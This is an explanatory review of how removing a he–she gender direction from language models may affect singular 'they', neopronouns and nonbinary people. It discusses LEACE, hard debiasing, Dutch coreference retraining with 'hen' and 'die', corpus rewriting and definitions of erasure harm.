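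In one answer, a model identified "aer" as the object form of "ae" by comparing it with "him" and "them". In another, a model called Keith "he" throughout its reasoning, although Keith's declared pronoun was "co". Written reasoning can therefore repeat a wrong pronoun. Gautam also found that some models appealed to gender stereotypes about names and occupations.

### No direct test found

A limited search found no study that fits a he–she eraser to a recent language model and then measures the effect on a stated "they", on "xe" or on "nonbinary". The closest work is by Cyberey and colleagues, whose pronoun test includes a neutral option but does not state anyone's pronouns.

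They also applied their projection to eight models asked to name the gender in a sentence. The typical gap between the probabilities of feminine and masculine answers fell from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.65 to 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B. But the gap closes whether a model gives more neutral answers or divides its guesses evenly between the two genders, so it cannot show how neutral answers changed. Chen and colleagues tested neutral wording in search models, but added gender directions instead of projecting them out.

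RUFF contains most of what a direct test needs. One could fit the removal on "he" and "she" alone, then compare accuracy on "he", "she", "they" and "xe" before and after the removal, with and without a second person in the text. The second person's pronoun should vary, so that copying it isn't mistaken for a push toward one gender. The test would also need to remove a comparable direction unrelated to gender, a control that the picture experiment lacked. For "nonbinary", one could reuse the reversed task from MISGENDERED+ to see whether the model still answers "non-binary" after the removal when a sentence uses "xe". One could also add sentences that describe someone as nonbinary but use "he" or "she".

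## Three remedies: a third category, more examples, or no removal

Removing a direction fitted on "he" and "she" can leave the representation of "they" unchanged, shift it or damage it, depending on the method. One remedy is to include "they" in the removal, so that all three pronouns lose what distinguishes them. Another is to train models on more text that uses "they" and neopronouns. Some researchers instead limit their work to men and women and say so, while others propose handling pronouns without gender classes.

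### Erasing "he", "she" and "they" together

The argument for a third category is equal treatment. In the search-engine example, removing the he–she direction can rank John and Mary equally but still rank a student whose page uses "they" above or below both. Erasing the differences among all three pronouns would prevent a linear classifier from identifying which one a page uses. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) gives LEACE for any number of classes. LEACE makes the classes' average vectors equal, which generally means removing two directions for three pronouns.

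Leaving any pronoun out of the removal also carries a risk. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) reports that hard debiasing can make bias worse in systems built on the embedding, because exempt words such as "he" and "she" remain a clear signal of gender. The alternative it studies, strong debiasing, treats every word in the vocabulary as neutral. Removing the direction from "he" and "she" but not "they" could leave a similar signal that would single out only the people who use "they".

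A three-way erasure may leave the model unable to tell which pronoun to use. Strong debiasing gives every word in an equalised set the same vector. If the set were {he, she, they}, the equalise step would give the three words a common part and let them differ only within the gender subspace, which the projection then deletes. "They" would lose its plural meaning along with everything else that separates it from "he". LEACE is gentler because it equalises averages, so individual occurrences can still differ. But in some language models the link between a person and a stated "they" seems to overlap with gender stereotypes, so erasing the three-way distinction could weaken both.

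How much this matters depends on the task. A system that writes summaries of candidates needs their pronouns, but one that only scores résumés doesn't, so I think the case for including "they" is good when the task is only scoring.

Even for scoring, a rare third class creates a problem. LEACE moves every class average to the average of the whole dataset. Suppose 75% of the examples use "he", 24% "she" and 1% "they", with the values from the worked example (1.0, −0.6 and 0.3). The shared average is then 0.61, so "they" moves from 0.3 toward the original value for "he", even though it has its own class. Balancing the three classes would avoid this, but it requires enough examples of "they".

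Those examples are scarce in the usual test data. In the three standard benchmarks that Simai and colleagues used, every concept has only two classes. One benchmark labels biographies with one of two genders, and the other two label text as African-American or Standard American English.

### The objection to a single third gender

Someone who builds a third class also has to decide what belongs in it. Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy (2022), in *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns*, discuss sorting pronouns into male, female and "other". They grant that an "other" class can include any new pronoun, but object that the sorting still makes assumptions about people's identities and that a small mixed class next to two large ones will inevitably lead to discrimination.

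Dev and colleagues also warn against treating nonbinary genders as a "monolithic third category", which they say people perceive as harmful. They cite their survey for this, but only one person makes the point in the published responses. That respondent objected to every model that sorts people by gender, arguing that nonbinary people do not all share one identity and that a distinct third gender would erase them too.

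The survey could not have settled the question anyway. The researchers recruited its 19 respondents through social media and mailing lists at universities and organisations. All were familiar with AI, and most were researchers, software engineers or students. All but two were white, none were Black, Indigenous or Latinx, and 12 lived in the United States. Dev and colleagues describe it mainly as a trial of the survey's design. Respondents could choose "third-gender" as their own gender, and the published results show nobody choosing it, although one person wrote of being "somewhere between male and a third gender space".

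The Gender Census offers better support for the respondent's premise, since people typed thousands of different identity words into it. The premise also matters for LEACE, because if researchers fit it with a class called "nonbinary", the guarantee covers only that class's average. Representations of agender people who use "xe" and genderfluid people who use "she" could fall on opposite sides of that average and remain easy to tell apart. Defining the class by the pronoun "they" would be more honest, because it doesn't require assuming anyone's gender, but it would leave out "xe".

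Most of the survey's concrete examples instead concern systems that cannot handle "they" or neopronouns. Respondents tried online demonstrations of three language tools. One, coreference resolution, identifies expressions that refer to the same person or thing. Given a text about Alice Smith, who plays for a soccer team, followed by a sentence in which "they" scored the most goals of any player, the tool linked "they" to the team. A respondent pointed out that the same mistake in hiring could credit a nonbinary applicant's achievements to a group. An erasure that blurs the singular "they" would make such mistakes more likely.

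More recent interviews suggest that neutral wording does not satisfy everyone either. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), participants judged ChatGPT's answers to prompts about a nonbinary person, a woman, a man and a "person". Nonbinary participants criticised the answers about nonbinary people as stereotypical and condescending, and one complained that they reduced a person to a struggle over gender. Some nonbinary participants liked the neutrality of the "person" answers, but others thought these answers overlooked what is specific to nonbinary people. A model that stops distinguishing the three groups would therefore please only some of the people it is meant to treat equally.

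### Teaching a Dutch system new pronouns

If models handle "they" and "xe" badly because their training data contains too few examples, adding more should help. *Transforming Dutch* (Van Boven, Du and Nguyen, 2024) tested this on coreference resolution and compared it with hiding the pronouns from the system during training.

Dutch is a hard case because its gender-neutral pronouns are new. "Hen" won a 2016 vote among 500 members of the transgender community, and nonbinary people now also use "die". Both words already had other meanings, "hen" as the plural "them" and "die" as "that" or "who". The researchers trained the system on 625 documents from a corpus of 861 documents and about a million words. The corpus contained no gender-neutral pronoun for a single person, and 79.1% of its third-person pronouns were masculine.

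The researchers made versions of the test documents that differed only in their pronouns. They replaced names with codes and gendered nouns with neutral ones, so "hen" would not clash with a word like "father". Their score is the percentage of pronouns for which the system finds at least one correct earlier mention of the person. This is lenient because it does not count any wrong links the system also makes.

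They tried two ways of improving the coreference system's score for "hen" and "die". One replaced the pronouns with tags for their grammatical roles, in the hope that the system would learn to recognise any word in that position. The other rewrote the training documents so that half used "hen" and half used "die". They tried each method both by training the system from scratch and by continuing to train the existing one.

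| Training | hij (he) | zij (she) | hen | die | Six neopronouns, never trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4 | 86.7 | 75.9 | 57.5 | 46.7 |
| Hidden, afresh | 76.5 | 82.8 | 71.6 | 61.9 | 48.0 |
| Hidden, continued | 89.3 | 88.8 | 72.9 | 57.2 | 49.6 |
| Rewritten, afresh | 86.9 | 89.1 | 88.0 | 89.4 | 51.7 |
| Rewritten, continued | 90.5 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.6 | 53.4 |

Rewriting, unlike hiding, nearly closed the gap. Rewriting also did no lasting harm to "hij" and "zij". The version with continued training lost only 0.58 points on a general measure of coreference on the unaltered test documents.

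Just seven rewritten documents, three or four for each pronoun, raised the score from 78.8 to 85.1 for "hen" and from 65.8 to 78.4 for "die". With 30 documents, the scores were 87.3 and 83.7. The starting scores differ from those in the table because this experiment used a single training run.

The last column of the table shows that learning "hen" and "die" barely helped with neopronouns the system had not been trained on. Van Boven and colleagues write that their method extends to such pronouns, but that claim refers to a further experiment in which they trained on each neopronoun separately. Training on three documents raised the average score from 49.7 to 67.3, and training on 15 raised it to 84.5. Before any training, spelling made a large difference. "Zhij", a blend of "hij" and "zij", scored 84.6, while "zem" scored 35.7.

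The system therefore learned two gender-neutral pronouns without learning to handle such pronouns in general. This result comes from one coreference system in one language, but it gives reason to doubt that a removal fitted on "he", "she" and "they" would treat "xe" like "they".

### Why hiding the pronouns failed

The Dutch system was trained on tags but tested on real pronouns, so its training data did not include the pronouns in the test. Lauscher and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment in English with the same kind of coreference model. From a baseline of 80.6, the score fell by 21.2 points when they hid the pronouns only in the test, but by only 4.2 when they hid them in both training and testing. They also hid "I", "you" and "we", so hiding only third-person pronouns would probably lower the score less.

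Hiding can therefore work if the model gets the same kind of input in training and in use. Removing a gender direction from a finished language model resembles the case with the large loss, because the later layers learned to use what the edit deletes. Some further training after the edit might recover part of the loss. The 21.2 points can't be used to estimate the loss from removing a gender direction, since a tag hides far more than gender.

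The Dutch results also do not show whether the system would handle "hen" correctly for someone with a strongly masculine or feminine name, because the researchers replaced all names with codes. Van Boven and colleagues add that the gains may not carry over to what nonbinary people actually write, since the rewritten text still came from a binary-gendered setting. They also note that they did not involve nonbinary people in designing the study.

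### Rewriting everyone as "they"

In English, rewriting usually means replacing "he" and "she" with "they". Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *They, Them, Theirs*, built a tool that does this and adjusts the verbs, so that "he grows" becomes "they grow". On 500 test sentences, fewer than 1% of the words in its output were wrong. They suggested using the output as training data, and restricted the task to sentences about one person to avoid ambiguity.

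Bartl and Leavy (2024), in *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, applied a different rewriting tool to a corpus of about 250 million words from websites, news and Wikipedia. The tool changed every "he" and "she" to "they" and replaced 91 gendered nouns with neutral ones. Bartl and Leavy trained one word2vec embedding on the original text and another on the rewritten text, then applied hard debiasing to the first for comparison. In the first five rows of the table, a score nearer 0 means a weaker stereotype. The last two rows show how well a program could separate the 500 most masculine-leaning words from the 500 most feminine-leaning ones.

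| Measure | Original | Rewritten | Hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names: career or family | 1.28 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Maths or arts | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Science or arts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Male- or female-dominated professions | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Computing or childcare | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Sorting into two groups without labels | 66% | 64% | 93% |
| Classifier trained with labels | 98% | 96% | 100% |

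Rewriting weakened the stereotypes a little, and hard debiasing nearly eliminated them on this measure. But hard debiasing also made the two groups of words easier to separate, which fits the earlier finding that words with similar biases stay together. Bartl and Leavy conclude that rewriting has the more comprehensive effect, which seems too strong a claim for a drop of two percentage points. In two of their five tests, the effect size rose after rewriting, from 1.37 to 1.51 for maths and arts and from 0.86 to 1.04 for science and arts.

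None of these tests measures "they". After the rewriting, its vector has to represent every context in which the corpus once had "he" or "she", as well as its own. If the corpus had the same proportions as English Wikipedia, about 61% of the contexts for the new "they" would come from "he", 19% from "she" and 20% from the original "they". The word would then inherit more associations from "he" than from "she", and I would expect it to lean toward "man" more than before. This remedy could therefore cause the push toward the masculine pole that a removal is supposed to avoid.

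Rewriting equal numbers of "he" and "she" sentences should reduce the problem. One could check by measuring where "they" falls between words such as "man" and "woman" in both embeddings, since the rewritten text contains no "he" or "she" from which to compute the usual he–she direction. Van Boven and colleagues' "hen" examples probably inherited a similar masculine skew, because most of them replaced masculine pronouns, and a coreference score would not reveal it.

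Rewriting every "he" and "she" as "they" also loses information about people. One of Bartl and Leavy's sentences concerns a firefighter named Zachary, who avoids commitments because his parents had a troubled relationship. In the rewritten version, it is unclear whether Zachary or the parents avoid commitments. Because the rewritten text uses "they" for everybody, an embedding trained on it does not capture that some people use the pronoun and others don't. Bartl and Leavy accept the loss of "he" and "she" in a proof of concept, but suggest rewriting only some of the pronouns, or only those that refer to people in general.

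### Keeping to two genders and saying so

Most research attempts none of these remedies. The 2025 survey *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* found that 72 of the studies it covered (67.9%) represent gender only as male and female. Eighteen considered nonbinary identities, and eight considered transgender identities.

Some researchers explain why they include only two genders. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares a model's assumptions with official US employment figures, which count only men and women. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), which presents translation tests for Basque, follows the grammar of the languages it studies. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) adds feminine forms to Polish training data but no nonbinary ones, because these are not yet standardised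 and the study aims to describe usage rather than prescribe it. All three acknowledge that this leaves nonbinary people out. *GKnow* also cites common practice in earlier research.

The argument from employment figures is sound for a comparison that needs a baseline. The Polish argument is technically weaker, since the Dutch system learned "hen" from a handful of documents although the word had never appeared in its corpus as a singular pronoun. It is stronger as an argument about respect, because if the researchers had picked one nonbinary form and trained a model to use it, they would have chosen for people who have not agreed on one. Sun and colleagues similarly say they do not prescribe any form as correct.

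But covering only men and women is easier to excuse in a measurement than in an edit, even when researchers state that limit. A study that measures bias between men and women leaves other people out but doesn't otherwise affect them, whereas an edit fitted on men and women, such as the one in Karvonen and Marks's work on résumés, changes the vector of every "they" the model processes. Researchers who publish such an edit could state which pronouns they fitted it on and report, before and after the edit, how accurately the model handles people whose stated pronoun is "they".

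### Pronouns without fixed classes

Lauscher and colleagues go further and question whether a model should have gender classes for pronouns at all. They argue that English pronouns are becoming an open class, like nouns, so people can keep adding new ones. Besides "xe" and "ze", some people use pronouns made from nouns ("star", "starself"), emojis, numbers or their own names. A search of 127 million lines of Reddit text for words ending in "self" or "selves" found "themself" 24,697 times and "xemself" 24 times, while many of the noun-based forms appeared only once. Pronouns this rare don't appear often enough for anyone to collect sufficient natural examples of each.

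The researchers set out five requirements. A model should not guess anyone's identity or pronouns from cues such as a name. It should handle existing neopronouns, accept new ones at any time, and allow a person to have several or to change them. People who interact with a system should be able to set their own pronouns. The researchers judge that ordinary training meets none of these requirements, hiding pronouns meets all but the last, and only adding the pronouns afterwards, when the system is in use, meets all five. The system would start with a generic "they" and switch once it learns a person's pronouns, possibly by simply replacing words in the text.

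This would make removal much less risky. If the model's internal vectors only need to record that a pronoun refers to a particular person, and a later step fills in "xe" or "she" from what that person has said, then removing gender from the vectors does not remove the information needed to choose the pronoun. The model would still have to keep track of which person is meant, and the later step would have to get the grammar right ("they are", "xe is").

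Lauscher and colleagues tested hiding pronouns but not this last step, and they based the requirements on their own expertise and informal feedback. The proposal also depends on people telling the system their pronouns, which can itself be risky. A respondent to Dev and colleagues' survey warned that systems that link information across contexts could reveal that someone is trans or nonbinary. Keeping pronouns only for the conversation in which a person gives them would be safer than storing them in a profile.

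### When leaving a group out is a harm

Concept erasure is an operation on vectors, and whether it contributes to the erasure of people depends on what the edited system then does. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* defines erasure by comparing a system's actual output with a better alternative. Erasure has occurred if the output gives less weight to a person, group or topic than the alternative would, and in doing so repeats a social pattern that ought not to continue. The output and the alternative must both reflect what the task gives the system to work with, so a summary cannot erase a fact that was never in the document.

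If an applicant's résumé doesn't mention gender, an edited model that summarises it without mentioning gender hasn't erased anything. Leaving nonbinary people out of the system's labels can even protect them here, since a system that assigned genders would have to guess. Sun and colleagues say research should avoid inferring pronouns that nobody has given.

The résumé might also come with a reference letter that calls the applicant "they". If the edited model writes "he", or credits the applicant's work to a team, its output is worse than one that uses singular "they" for the applicant. The definition counts misgendering as erasure of the individual's gender, and also of trans and nonbinary identities in society. If the model keeps "they" because the removal was fitted only on "he" and "she", that narrower removal protected the applicant, and a three-way erasure that lost the pronoun would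 have been worse.

In a ranking, the same omission can do harm if the edit places John and Mary level but leaves an equally qualified applicant lower because their page uses "they". *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* lists displacement in a ranking among the ways erasure can happen. A test would rank the same page with each pronoun, before and after the edit, and compare the positions. If the "they" version was already lower, the edit did not cause the gap, but a fairness claim based only on John and Mary would hide it.

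The definition also allows an alternative that the present system cannot produce, such as more labels than a two-gender classifier has. The lack of a third class in a benchmark explains why researchers have not corrected a ranking for people who use "they", but under this definition those people may still have lost something.
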